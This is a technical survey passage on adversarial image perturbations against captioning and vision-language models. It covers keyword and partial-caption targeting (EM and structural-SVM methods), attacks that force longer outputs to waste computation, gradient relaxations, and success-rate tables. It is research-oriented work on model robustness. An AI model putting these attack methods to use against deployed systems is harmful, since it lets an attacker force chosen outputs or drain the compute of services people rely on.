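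An Inception-v3 image has about 268,000 pixel values, so opposing gradients will rarely cancel in every direction at once, and momentum in the optimiser can carry the image past a point where it would otherwise stall. The keyword attack usually succeeded, and its failures are consistent with occasional stalls. Among the images where the attack missed at least one of three keywords, raising the constant $c$ from 100 to 10,000 increased the average perturbation size from 12.95 to 29.37 but the average number of keywords in the caption only from 1.52 to 1.59. The main obstacle was evidently not a lack of room for a larger perturbation. Ordinary local minima could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the changing prefix caused the failures.

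The attacker can often avoid the problem by targeting a complete sentence that contains the keywords. In the example, this changes the gradient from zero to 1.44. The attacker gives up the freedom to accept any sentence with the right words, but that freedom may not help much, since complete captions required smaller perturbations than three keywords did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Goals that no target sentence can express

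Some attackers can't write down a target because they care about a property of the output rather than its wording. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022), from a different group than Show-and-Fool, is designed to make captioners waste computation by writing long captions, since each additional word requires another call to the decoder. Its loss lowers the logit of the stop word relative to the average logit at every position, using the model's own most probable words as the prefix.

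Suppressing only the stop word may leave the earlier words unchanged. If they already form a complete sentence, the stop word is hard to suppress because the earlier words still make it likely. To "break output dependency", the attack therefore adds a second term that lowers the logits of whichever words the model currently chooses. Once other words replace them, the attack continues from the new caption. This doesn't require differentiating the model's choice of words. On four captioners with CNN encoders and recurrent decoders, the attack increased the number of decoder calls by up to 484%.

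*Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai et al., 2024) describes an attack with the same goal on vision-language models. Many of these models draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so the prefix can differ between runs on the same image, which makes it hard to optimise a loss tied to particular output tokens. The attack instead lowers the average probability of the stop token over all positions. Two additional loss terms flatten the probabilities at each position and make the hidden states of the generated tokens more varied. The outputs became 7.87 times as long on MSCOCO images and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet images.

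Both attacks succeed without information about which word will replace the current one. They only need to keep the model writing, so almost any continuation will do. Disrupting the current caption helps much less when an attacker needs a specific word after a prefix that is still changing.

### Smooth substitutes for a chosen word

The attacker can also replace the argmax with something that has a useful derivative. A decoder represents each word by a vector called an embedding. The attacker can feed the decoder the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities, instead of the embedding of the chosen word. This average changes smoothly with the pixels, so backpropagation can account for the effect of one word on the next.

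In the two-word captioner at $x = -0.5$, the mixture is 38% "cat" and 62% "dog". If the logit of "sleeps" after a mixture is the weighted average of its logits after the two words, the gradient for the keywords "cat" and "sleeps" is +0.28 instead of zero. It stays positive for every $x$, so the attack reaches "cat sleeps".

However, the decoder never received blended words in training and won't receive them in use. In the example, "sleeps" has a probability of 0.29 after the blend but 0.38 after "dog", the word the model would have written. An attack can therefore lower the loss on blends without producing the intended caption.

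The Gumbel-softmax method brings the mixture closer to a single word. For word probabilities $p_i$, it draws a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution for each word and computes the weights

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\right)}$$

The word with the largest weight is an exact random sample from the model's probabilities. At a low temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight falls on that word, but the gradient becomes erratic. Raising the temperature smooths the gradient but blends more of the other words into the input.

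A straight-through estimate uses the real word in the forward pass and the derivative of the mixture in the backward pass. The decoder then receives only proper words, but the gradient is no longer that of the function computed in the forward pass. In the two-word captioner, using greedy choices and the same averaging assumption, the estimate is −0.15 at $x = -0.5$. The attack moves $x$ down to about −0.92 and stops, with the caption still "dog runs". At the starting point, replacing "dog" with "cat" would lower the probability of "sleeps" from 0.38 to 0.18, which pushes the estimate away from "cat". The estimate can't reflect the reversal of this comparison above $x = 0$. The example doesn't rank the two methods, because the straight-through estimate could work better than the mixture on a different captioner.

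Published attacks on language models often use these relaxations to edit the input text, which is made of discrete words. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) lets a transformer accept probability vectors in place of words and uses Gumbel-softmax to search for adversarial text. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) applies the technique to translation. An image attacker doesn't need to relax the input, because pixels can change by small amounts.

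*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early attack on translation and summarisation models, uses nearly the same keyword loss as Show-and-Fool, with one backward pass per iteration and a decoder that receives its own previous word. Most of the method, however, deals with the input text. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the input embeddings freely and then replaced each with the nearest real word's embedding, the keyword attack failed on all 100 sequences they tried. They had to return the embeddings to real words during the search too.

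Two other attacks are closer to attacking a captioner because they pass gradients through generated words. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020), one network generates text and passes it to a classifier. The argmax between them blocks the gradient, so the classifier receives Gumbel-softmax mixtures of embeddings during training. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) does the same at each step of generation. In both attacks, the attacker owns and trains the text generator. Attacking a captioner this way would require placing the mixtures inside the victim's own decoder, which white-box access allows.

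### Learning from sampled captions

A policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, leaves the words discrete. The attacker samples complete captions from the model and gives each a reward $R(S)$, for example 1 if it contains all the keywords and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(S)\, \nabla_x \log P(S \mid x)\right]$$

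Once the attacker has drawn a caption, its words are constants, so the gradient on the right-hand side is the exact teacher-forced gradient. The attacker doesn't have to differentiate the choice of words or the reward. The average also accounts for the effect of early words on later ones, because changing the image changes how often the model produces each whole caption.

The estimate is noisy because samples often earn little or no reward. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) refers to the estimator's "notorious variance". For the keywords "cat" and "sleeps" at $x = -0.5$, only 6.9% of samples are "cat sleeps". Each of those contributes 1.44 and the rest contribute zero, for an average of 0.10. That average has the right sign, but an attacker who drew ten captions would have about an even chance of getting an estimate of zero. With a real captioner, three keywords unrelated to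 the picture might not appear together in millions of samples, so the attacker would need a reward that gives credit for partial success.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes a black-box attack that treats sequence generation as reinforcement learning. Here too, the attacker trains their own function, which produces inputs for the victim model.

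Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, dealt with an obstacle that is easy to confuse with the choice of words. They wanted to attack the measure by which people judge a model, such as a speech recogniser's word error rate, and such measures often have no useful derivative. For a reference output $y$ and the model's current output $\hat{y}$, their loss is

$$P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\text{score}(y) - \text{score}(\hat{y}) < \gamma\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

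The error measure $\ell$ enters only as a fixed weight at each step, and the gradient passes through the two scores. At the smallest distortion tested, an attack using this gradient produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as an attack on the recogniser's usual training loss. Targeted attacks on speech were much less reliable. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the recogniser tended to produce a wrong transcript that didn't resemble the target either.

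That recogniser doesn't feed its transcribed characters back into the network, so the experiment didn't involve a changing prefix. The loss could still work for a captioner. Both scores would be log-probabilities of known sentences, each computed with the sentence's own words as the prefix, so both gradients would be exact. The loss would also compare the target with a whole rival caption, which addresses Xu and colleagues' objection to scoring rival words after the target's prefix. The attacker would have to decode again after each step to find the current rival, and still couldn't use the gradient to predict the next rival.

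Attackers can also work without gradients. In *AICAttack*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) used attention to select pixels in an image, then searched for new colours using only the captioner's outputs. Their search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidates and recombines the better ones. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sarizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) tried to change the class of a translation, such as the sentiment of a film review. They replaced words in the source text, queried the translation model and passed each translation to a classifier. This kind of search can be used whether the output is a label or a sentence, but it has to find useful changes by trial and error, whereas a white-box attacker can use a gradient.

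### Does exposure bias matter to the attacker?

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias, a model's unfamiliarity with its own imperfect prefixes, harms the text it generates, even without an attacker.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, argued that errors accumulate. They used a bound from imitation learning, in which systems learn by copying an expert. If a model's average error per word is $\epsilon$ when the prefix is correct, its total error over $T$ words generated from its own earlier output lies between $T\epsilon$, where errors don't build on each other, and $T^2\epsilon$. In GPT-2 continuations of up to 512 tokens, the total grew almost quadratically. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than the lower limit, beam search 70% more and random sampling 39% more.

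He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had found little effect. They gave a transformer either human-written prefixes or prefixes it had generated, and compared the quality of what it wrote next. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio of the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, where 1 means no difference. Even when they shuffled the words of the human prefixes, the ratio rose only to between 1.06 and 1.10, and the model often returned to reasonable text, a behavior they called self-recovery.

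The two results conflict less than they seem to. He et al. sampled at random, which also gave the lower excess error in Arora et al.'s comparison. He et al. also used shorter texts and compared the quality of whole passages, while Arora et al. measured how far each word's probabilities departed from those of a reference model. Both groups studied open-ended text, whereas a captioner has an image to draw on. Schmidt argued that past words matter less when a model has such a source, especially through attention. Captions are also short. In the bound, the worst case is 11 times the best for 11 words and 512 times the best for 512 tokens.

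For a complete target caption under greedy decoding, exposure bias doesn't affect whether the attack works, because if the target word scores highest at every position under teacher forcing, the model will produce the target caption. Exposure bias matters when the attack narrowly fails and the model continues from a wrong word. The failures of Chen and colleagues' attack suggest that captioners often recover from this. With $c = 10$, the failed captions had a BLEU score against the target of 0.725 for single words and 0.415 for phrases of up to four words. However, these scores could result from either an early mistake followed by a recovery or a mistake near the end.

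The guarantee for greedy decoding applies only when the loss is computed with the same prompt that the model receives when it generates text. This explains an apparent counterexample from Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026). *Corrupted but Correct* perturbed 200 MSCOCO images to make the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL output "A coconut." It reports that for nine images, the teacher-forced loss fell almost to zero, yet the model still described the original picture when generating freely. The loss used to identify these images was computed without a text prompt, but the model wrote its descriptions in response to one, which changes the logits.

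Their explanation of the gap also conflicts with a loss near zero. They reported that after "A", the token for "coconut" ranked 3,488th in the vocabulary for all 200 images, with and without the perturbation. A token at that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, which adds at least about 8.2 to the loss. The average over the target's three tokens is then at least 2.7, because the other two terms can't be negative. The near-zero loss and the rank must therefore come from different calculations. The identical rank for 200 different photographs suggests that the rank measurement did not depend on the image.

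## What if the attacker prescribes only some of the words?

The partial captions of Xu and colleagues fall between a complete target caption and a list of keywords. The attacker fixes the words at some positions and accepts any words at the others, as in "A man riding a ___ down a street". The fixed words are called observed and the free ones latent. Unlike Show-and-Fool's keywords, which can appear anywhere in the sentence, each observed word must appear at its assigned position.

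Write $S_O$ for the observed words and $S_H$ for the latent ones. Any filling of the blanks will do, so the attacker wants to maximise a sum over all of them:

$$P(S_O \mid x) = \sum_{S_H} P(S_O, S_H \mid x)$$

This is the marginal probability of the observed words. Each term is the probability of one complete caption, which teacher forcing can compute. The sum is hard to compute because it has $|V|^k$ terms for $k$ latent words and a vocabulary of $|V|$ words. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used a vocabulary of 10,096 words for SCST, a captioner that Xu and colleagues later attacked. With that vocabulary, one latent word gives 10,096 terms, two give about 100 million and three give about a trillion.

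Only blanks before the last observed word add terms to the sum. The probabilities of all possible continuations after that word sum to one whatever precedes them, so later blanks drop out of the formula.

### The gradient of the sum

Xu and colleagues had warned that the gradient of a structured loss may be difficult to derive. For this loss the derivation takes one line, because the gradient of a logarithm of a sum is a weighted average:

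$$\nabla_x \log P(S_O \mid x) = \sum_{S_H} P(S_H \mid S_O, x)\, \nabla_x \log P(S_O, S_H \mid x)$$

The gradients on the right-hand side are the exact teacher-forced gradients of the completed captions. Each is weighted by the probability of that caption's filling given all the observed words, including those after the blank. No step involves an argmax, so the marginal probability changes smoothly with the pixels.

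The two-word captioner from the previous section, whose image is a single number $x$, shows how the average behaves. At $x = -0.5$ it writes "dog runs". Suppose the attacker wants "sleeps" as the second word and leaves the first word latent. The marginal probability is

$$P(\text{sleeps}) = s(x)\,s(x-1) + s(-x)\,s(-1-x)$$

which is $0.069 + 0.235$, or about 0.30, at the starting point. "Cat sleeps" supplies 23% of that total and has a gradient of +1.44. "Dog sleeps" supplies 77% and has a gradient of −1.00. The weighted average is −0.45, so the attack lowers $x$, and the caption becomes "dog sleeps" once $x$ passes −1. That is the nearer of the two solutions, since "cat sleeps" would require moving $x$ all the way up to 1. From a starting point above 0, the same gradient would lead to "cat sleeps" instead.

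Here the sum has two terms, but with a real vocabulary it has many more, so the attacker would like a shortcut. One exists for Markov chains, where each word depends only on the word before it. The attacker can merge all the fillings that end in the same word, and the work then grows only in proportion to the number of positions. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that this fails for recurrent networks and transformers because their predictions depend on the entire history. Two fillings that end in the same word still lead to different probabilities for the next one.

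Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that no general shortcut exists unless some problems believed to be hard turn out to be easy. They constructed an artificial model that writes $m$ random bits and reads them as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. The sentence ends right after the bits if the values satisfy the formula, and one symbol later if they don't. The probability that it ends right after the bits is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$, so computing it exactly means counting the solutions, which is #P-hard. The same construction shows that finding the single most probable filling is NP-hard. Fixing a prefix, by contrast, requires no extra computation, because the model continues from there.

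These worst-case results concern models built to be difficult cases. A captioner gives nearly all of its words a negligible probability at any one position, so a few fillings may account for most of the sum. Adding up only some of the terms always gives a lower bound, and Boyd and colleagues used beam search to find the large ones. They also estimated such sums by sampling only sequences that satisfy the constraint and weighting each one to correct for the restriction. On GPT-2, this estimate had a sixth of the variance of ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. An attacker could apply this method to a partial caption by drawing the latent words from the captioner, fixing the observed ones, and weighting each sample's gradient by the probability of the observed words. Xu and colleagues used two other methods.

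### Estimating a distribution for each blank

Their first method is a form of expectation maximisation (EM), a standard technique for models with unknown quantities. It replaces the true distribution over fillings with an estimate $q$ that treats the latent words as independent of each other. For any $q$,

$$\log P(S_O \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_{S_H} q(S_H) \log \frac{P(S_O, S_H \mid x)}{q(S_H)}$$

with equality when $q$ is the true distribution of the latent words given the observed ones. The attack alternates between improving $q$ and improving the image.

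In the E step, Xu and colleagues hold the perturbation fixed and go through the caption from left to right. At each blank, they average each vocabulary word's log-probability over the estimated fillings of the earlier blanks, then convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to one.

The M step holds $q$ fixed and uses the Adam optimiser to change the perturbation $\delta$. The objective is the average log-probability of the completed captions under $q$, minus a penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$ on the size of the perturbation. To limit the computation, the average includes only the three most probable words at each blank, so three latent words need $3^3 = 27$ combinations instead of a trillion. The count still grows exponentially with the number of latent words. If the first and seventh words are observed and the five between them are latent, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations.

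The E step estimates each blank only from the words before it, although the correct distribution also depends on the observed words after it. In the two-word captioner at $x = -0.5$, it gives "cat" a weight of 38% and "dog" 62%, which are their probabilities as first words. Taking "sleeps" into account would give 23% and 77%. The M step's gradient is therefore −0.08 instead of −0.45. Its sign is right here, but its magnitude is less than a fifth of the correct value. Textbook EM never lowers the marginal probability from one round to the next, but that guarantee requires the correct distribution in the E step.

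Treating the blanks as independent causes another problem when there are several. In "A cat sitting ___ ___ of a laptop", both "on top" and "in front" would fit. Suppose that "on" and "in" are equally probable in the first blank. After "on", "top" has probability 0.5, "a" 0.4 and "front" 0.001. After "in", "front" has probability 0.5, "a" 0.4 and "top" 0.001. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a low estimate to any word that is improbable after even one of the alternatives, so the estimate for the second blank is 90% "a" and 5% each for "top" and "front". The attack is then directed mainly at making "of" follow "on a" and "in a".

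### One filling against one rival

The other method keeps a single filling instead of a distribution over fillings. It adapts an algorithm from *Learning Structural SVMs with Latent Variables* (Yu and Joachims, 2009) for training models when some relevant information is missing, such as the position of a functional pattern in a strand of yeast DNA. A support vector machine (SVM) learns to score the correct answer above the others by a margin, and a structural SVM does this for whole sequences and other composite outputs.

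For an attack on a captioner, the loss compares two complete sentences:

$$\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2 + \max_{\hat S}\left[\log P(\hat S \mid x+\delta) + \Delta(\hat S)\right] - \max_{S_H} \log P(S_O, S_H \mid x+\delta)$$

The last term is the best completion of the target. The sentence $\hat S$ is its strongest rival, and $\Delta(\hat S)$ adds a bonus $\zeta$ for each observed position where the rival's word differs from the target's. Xu and colleagues set $\zeta$ to 1, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each such word by about 2.7. A rival can therefore still contribute to the objective after it has become less probable than the target.

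The attacker starts each round by filling the blanks from left to right with the most probable word, given the words already in place. The attacker then finds the rival, also from left to right, applying the bonus at the observed positions and choosing freely at the others. Both sentences are now fixed, so the gradient of the difference between their log-probabilities is exact. The attacker updates the perturbation to raise the target's log-probability and lower the rival's, then finds the rival again. These two steps repeat up to ten times before the attacker refills the blanks. If the rival is the completed target itself, the two log-probabilities cancel and only the size penalty remains.

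In the two-word captioner, the blank is filled with "dog" and the rival is "dog runs". The gradient of the difference is −1, so the attack lowers $x$ as before. Without a size penalty, the attack would continue to $x = -2$, where "sleeps" has its full margin, even though the caption already changes at $x = -1$.

Yu and Joachims could guarantee that their procedure improves its objective at every round because their scores are linear in the quantities being learned. The SVM attack has no such guarantee, because a captioner's log-probabilities are not linear in the pixels and the left-to-right searches may not find the best words for the open positions or the strongest competing caption. Its advantage is that it takes little computation. Each update runs two sentences through the decoder, and the work per update grows in proportion to the caption's length. For complete target captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell,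 the EM attack took an average of 95 seconds per image and the SVM attack took 28. On SCST, the times were 81 and 25 seconds.

### What the attacks achieved

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from the MSCOCO validation set. They ran each captioner on 4,000 other validation images and drew five of the resulting captions as targets for each attacked image. They made six partial captions from each target by randomly blanking out one, two or three words, or all but one, two or three. They always kept the first word, usually "a", and did not count it in these numbers. When only one to three other words remained, these came from positions two to seven because GPU memory was limited. An attack succeeded if every remaining word appeared at its exact position in the generated caption.

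Like Show-Attend-and-Tell, SCST supplies image features to the decoder at every word, but it is trained differently. After teacher-forced training, Rennie and colleagues sampled captions from it and raised the probability of those that scored higher on CIDEr than its greedy caption.

| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell: EM | Show-Attend-and-Tell: SVM | SCST: EM | SCST: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
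| 1 latent word | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| 2 latent words | 75.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| 3 latent words | 56.0% | 75.3% | 51.8% | 76.0% |
| 1 observed word | 89.1% | 85.0% | 63.4% | 56.9% |
| 2 observed words | 86.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| 3 observed words | 89.2% | 70.8% | 78.4% | 82.9% |

In the top four rows, each additional blank lowers the success rate on both models, and the drop is faster for the EM attack. Xu and colleagues attributed the decline to the uncertainty that latent words pass on to the observed words after them. In the failed EM attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell with three latent words, about 45% of the observed words were missing from their positions on average, so failures typically involved more than one wrong word. Part of this comes from the strict criterion, since one extra word early in the caption shifts all the later ones.

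But this decline comes from the added difficulty of the search, as with Show-and-Fool's keywords, and doesn't measure how well the captioner resists the attack. An attacker who put the original words back would have succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on Show-Attend-and-Tell, compared with 56.0% for the EM attack with three blanks. The average perturbation would also have been smaller, with an $L_2$ size of 4.28 instead of 4.86 for pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who starts with only the observed words must still find a sentence that the captioner can produce, but can do that before the attack starts.

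Freedom is worth more when the attacker cares about only a few words. With one observed word, the EM attack's average perturbation on Show-Attend-and-Tell was 3.03, 29% smaller than for a complete caption. (These averages include failed attempts, so the comparison is rough.)

The last three rows have no common trend. As the number of observed words rises from one to three, the SVM attack's success falls on Show-Attend-and-Tell and rises on SCST, while the EM attack's success stays roughly level on one model and rises on the other. Xu and colleagues suggested a trade-off in which each observed word adds a requirement but also makes the remaining latent words more predictable. The positions of the observed words probably matter as much, since a single observed word at position two has no latent word before it, while one at position seven has five.

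The paper describes the results on the two models as similar. This is true for one to three latent words, but with a single observed word the EM attack succeeded 89.1% of the time on the other model and 63.4% on SCST. SCST's training may have concentrated its probability on fewer sentences, leaving the attack fewer ways to fill in the remaining words, but nobody tested this explanation.

### Why one filling can beat many

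The SVM attack's lead with two and three latent words looks surprising, because the attack considers only one way of filling them in. Ping, Liu and Ihler (2014) criticised Yu and Joachims' method for this in *Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables*. They called a prediction based on the single most likely hidden values "overly optimistic" and got better results by summing over the hidden values, especially when these were very uncertain.

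In their problems, however, the hidden values are not part of the answer, whereas a captioner has to output one set of latent words along with the observed ones. Suppose the first word is "dog" with probability 0.4, "cat" with 0.3 and "bird" with 0.3, and "sleeps" follows "dog" with probability 0.1 but follows the other two with probability 0.95. The marginal probability of "sleeps" as the second word is 0.61. Yet greedy decoding produces "dog runs", and so does a beam search that keeps all three openings, because "dog runs" has a probability of 0.36 and "cat sleeps" only 0.285. A complete caption is certain to be produced if its probability is above one half, but a partial caption has no such threshold, since its probability can be spread over many fillings, none of which is produced. Raising the probability of one filling relative to its strongest rival is closer to what decides the output.

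That argument fits the results with two and three latent words but not those on Show-Attend-and-Tell with one to three observed words, where the EM attack did better. Xu and colleagues did not say which attack was better overall, because both depend on the settings of $\lambda$ and the SVM attack also depends on $\zeta$. In their supplementary tests with complete captions, changing $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the SVM attack's success on Show-Attend-and-Tell from 77.1% to 91.6% when $\lambda$ was 1, and from 93.5% to 98.2% when $\lambda$ was 0.1. Such choices could easily produce a gap of a few points between the attacks. The 19-point gap with three latent words is harder to explain this way, though Xu and colleagues reported no similar tests for partial captions.

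### Words that go together

Xu and colleagues showed a few failures of the SVM attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell. In one, the original image showed a small plane on a runway, and the target caption was "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer". The perturbed image produced "A small of people playing soccer in a field". They attributed the failure to collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together. "Playing soccer" is common in the training captions, so the attack put "soccer" in the second blank, and "game of soccer" rarely follows that word.

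Collocation is only part of the explanation, because the attack also chose that filling without looking at the words after the blank. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that after "playing", the word "soccer" has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.2, and that "game" has probability 0.001 after "playing soccer" but 0.5 after "playing a". After "playing", "a game" is then more than 160 times as probable as "soccer game". The left-to-right search still picks "soccer" because it is the more probable next word, and the attacker then tries to force "game" into a place where the decoder almost never puts it.

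The first blank in the same example had the same problem, because "small" is a likely word after "A" but makes no sense before "of people". The attack still forced "of people" after it, so an unlikely pair of words does not always stop the attack. Some successful attacks produced captions that are just as ungrammatical. With "riding" prescribed as the third word, the two methods made Show-Attend-and-Tell caption an image of a bathroom "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom" and "A small riding a small metal rail on a toilet".

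In another failure, the model originally captioned a photograph "A man is holding a skateboard in his hand". The target included "is" and, a little later, "in". After the attack, the caption read "A man is holding a brothers in his hand", with "in" at the wrong position. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the observed word "is" can precede almost anything and so does little to determine the next word, whereas the latent word "holding" strongly affects what comes after it.

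Latent words, the ones the attacker leaves unspecified, also tend to describe the actual picture. When the target fixed only "man", "standing" and "a" for a photograph of giraffes, one resulting caption was "A man standing next to a giraffe standing next to a fence". But a partial caption gives the attacker no control over whether the rest of the sentence stays accurate. *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) pursued that control with perturbations meant to delete chosen words from a caption while keeping the rest accurate.

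Filling blanks from left to right can produce ungrammatical captions even without an attack. In *Bidirectional Beam Search*, Sun, Lee and Batra (2017) used captioning models to fill in blanks in human captions. For "A man on ___ how to ski", ordinary beam search produced a filling that ended in "with a", leaving the phrase "with a how to". Choosing the best word for a single blank means scoring the rest of the sentence once for every word in the vocabulary. For a ten-word caption and SCST's vocabulary, that takes about 100,000 decoder steps, which is practical if the attacker does it only occasionally, but each additional blank multiplies the number of steps by 10,096. Sun and colleagues reduced the computation by adding a second network that reads the caption from right to left, and alternating between the two directions until the filling fit the words on both sides. For the same blank,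 their method produced "A man on skis is teaching a child how to ski". An attacker could fill the latent positions this way and use the result as a complete target caption, without needing a gradient through the second network.

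## Why are later words harder to control in some captioning models than in others?

An attacker has little control over the tenth word of a caption if changing the image barely affects that word's probability, even if the attacker can compute exact gradients. The image's influence fades along the caption at a rate that depends partly on where the image features enter the decoder.

### From a late word back to the pixels

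In Show-and-Tell the features enter once, before the first word. Let $L_t$ be the cross-entropy loss for the target word at position $t$, with the target's earlier words as the prefix. As before, $E$ is the encoder, $h_t$ is the decoder's state after $t$ steps, and $W$ turns the state into logits. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L_t = \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial h_0}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\right)^{\!\top} \cdots \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right)^{\!\top} W^{\top}\left(p_t - e_{S_t}\right)$$

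On the far right, $p_t$ is the vector of word probabilities, and $e_{S_t}$ has a 1 for the target word and a 0 for every other word. Their difference is the error at the output, which the matrix $W^\top$ converts into a gradient for the state $h_t$. Each factor $\partial h_k / \partial h_{k-1}$ is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the new state changes with each number in the old one. On its way to the encoder, the gradient passes through one Jacobian for the first word and ten for the tenth.

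A Jacobian can lengthen or shorten the gradient. If each one multiplied the gradient's length by 0.8, nine extra steps would leave about 13% of the original length, since $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$. A small perturbation can raise a word's log-probability by at most roughly the perturbation's $L_2$ size times the gradient's length. With 13% of the length, the same rise would take a perturbation about 7.5 times as large.

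An LSTM softens this decline. Part of its state is a memory cell $c_t$, which Vinyals and colleagues update by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content, $i_t$ and $f_t$ are the input and forget gates, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Along the direct route from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$, the Jacobian is just the forget gate. A component whose gate stays at 0.98 keeps 83% of its influence after nine steps, compared with 13% for a gate of 0.8. No single factor describes a real captioner, because each component has its own gate, whose value changes from word to word. The gates also depend on the LSTM's previous output, which adds more terms to the Jacobian. And the memory has a fixed size, so whatever space it devotes to the image is unavailable for keeping track of the sentence.

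Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, gave their captioner a shorter route. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who attacked captioners.) The attention mechanism's weighted mix of the region features $a_i$ is a context vector $v_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$, with weights $\alpha_{ti}$ that sum to one. It enters the LSTM and also goes straight to the output layer:

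$$z_t = A h_t + B v_t + C w_{t-1}$$

Here $w_{t-1}$ represents the previous word, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned matrices. The term $B v_t$ connects the tenth word to the image without any recurrent Jacobians. Image information from earlier steps still arrives through $h_t$, so the full gradient is a sum over direct and recurrent routes.

To see the difference, suppose the model's state is a single number that keeps 0.8 of its value at each step and adds 0.2 of the image feature. After nine steps, the image's total influence is 1, of which 0.13 comes from the initial input and 0.87 from the later ones. Without the later inputs, only the 0.13 would remain.

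### How much a trained captioner uses the image

Training determines how much a captioner relies on each of the routes its wiring provides. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, measured this in four captioners whose decoders were GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. One captioner received the image features as its initial state, one as its first input (as in Show-and-Tell), and one alongside every word. In the fourth, the features bypassed the GRU and joined its state just before the softmax. Tanti and colleagues fed each captioner its own captions and computed the gradient of each word's probability with respect to the image features.

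In nine-word captions, sensitivity to the image, measured by the gradient, peaked at the second and ninth words, which were nouns in 77% and 89% of cases. The ninth word was less sensitive to the image than the second in all four captioners, even though it was more often a noun. In one of them, image features never pass through the GRU, so recurrent Jacobians can't explain the decline there. Tanti and colleagues concluded that a longer prefix predicts the next word better and leaves less for the image to determine. The decline was steeper in the captioner that received the image only as its initial state, which suggests that the GRU also loses image information. All four captioners were about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image.

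A direct route from the image to each word can exist without having much effect. The captioner that received the image with every word had such a route, but its gradient was low throughout the caption. Tanti and colleagues thought that it had probably learned not to retain much visual information, since the same features would arrive again at the next step. This captioner had no attention mechanism, so the result may not carry over to Show-Attend-and-Tell.

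These measurements are gradients of word probabilities, but an attacker trying to replace a late word cares more about the logits. The gradient of a probability shrinks as the word becomes nearly certain, so a predictable late word can have a small gradient even if its logit responds strongly to the image.

Tanti (2019), in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, again found that the image's influence faded quickly when the image was used only to set the initial state, and much more slowly when it was added at the output. Under ordinary training, the captioner whose image influence faded quickly also produced the best captions of the four. Captions are short, and a captioner can evidently do well while relying on the words it has already generated to choose the later ones.

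### The results on Show-and-Tell

Xu and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell with the same EM and SVM methods and settings that had worked well on Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, but the attacks succeeded much less often. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on complete captions and on partial captions with one observed word.

| Captioner and encoder | Complete caption: EM | Complete caption: SVM | One observed word: EM | One observed word: SVM |
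|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | 99.3% | 98.1% | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| SCST, ResNet-101 | 99.2% | 98.0% | 63.4% | 56.9% |
| Show-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | 34.3% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Show-and-Tell, Inception-v3 | 44.0% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 28.7% |

The choice of encoder made a difference of about ten points for complete captions. It can't explain the gap between the captioners, which reaches 65 points for the EM attack when both use a ResNet-101 encoder.

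Xu and colleagues attributed the gap to the fact that Show-and-Tell receives the image only once. They wrote that the gradients of the observed and latent words are multiplied before they reach the image. In fact, gradients from different words are added, and the Jacobians of the steps in between are multiplied, but this correction doesn't weaken the argument. If the argument is right, words near the end should be harder to control, and Xu and colleagues did find that success fell over the first seven positions, with both attacks and for both kinds of target in the table.

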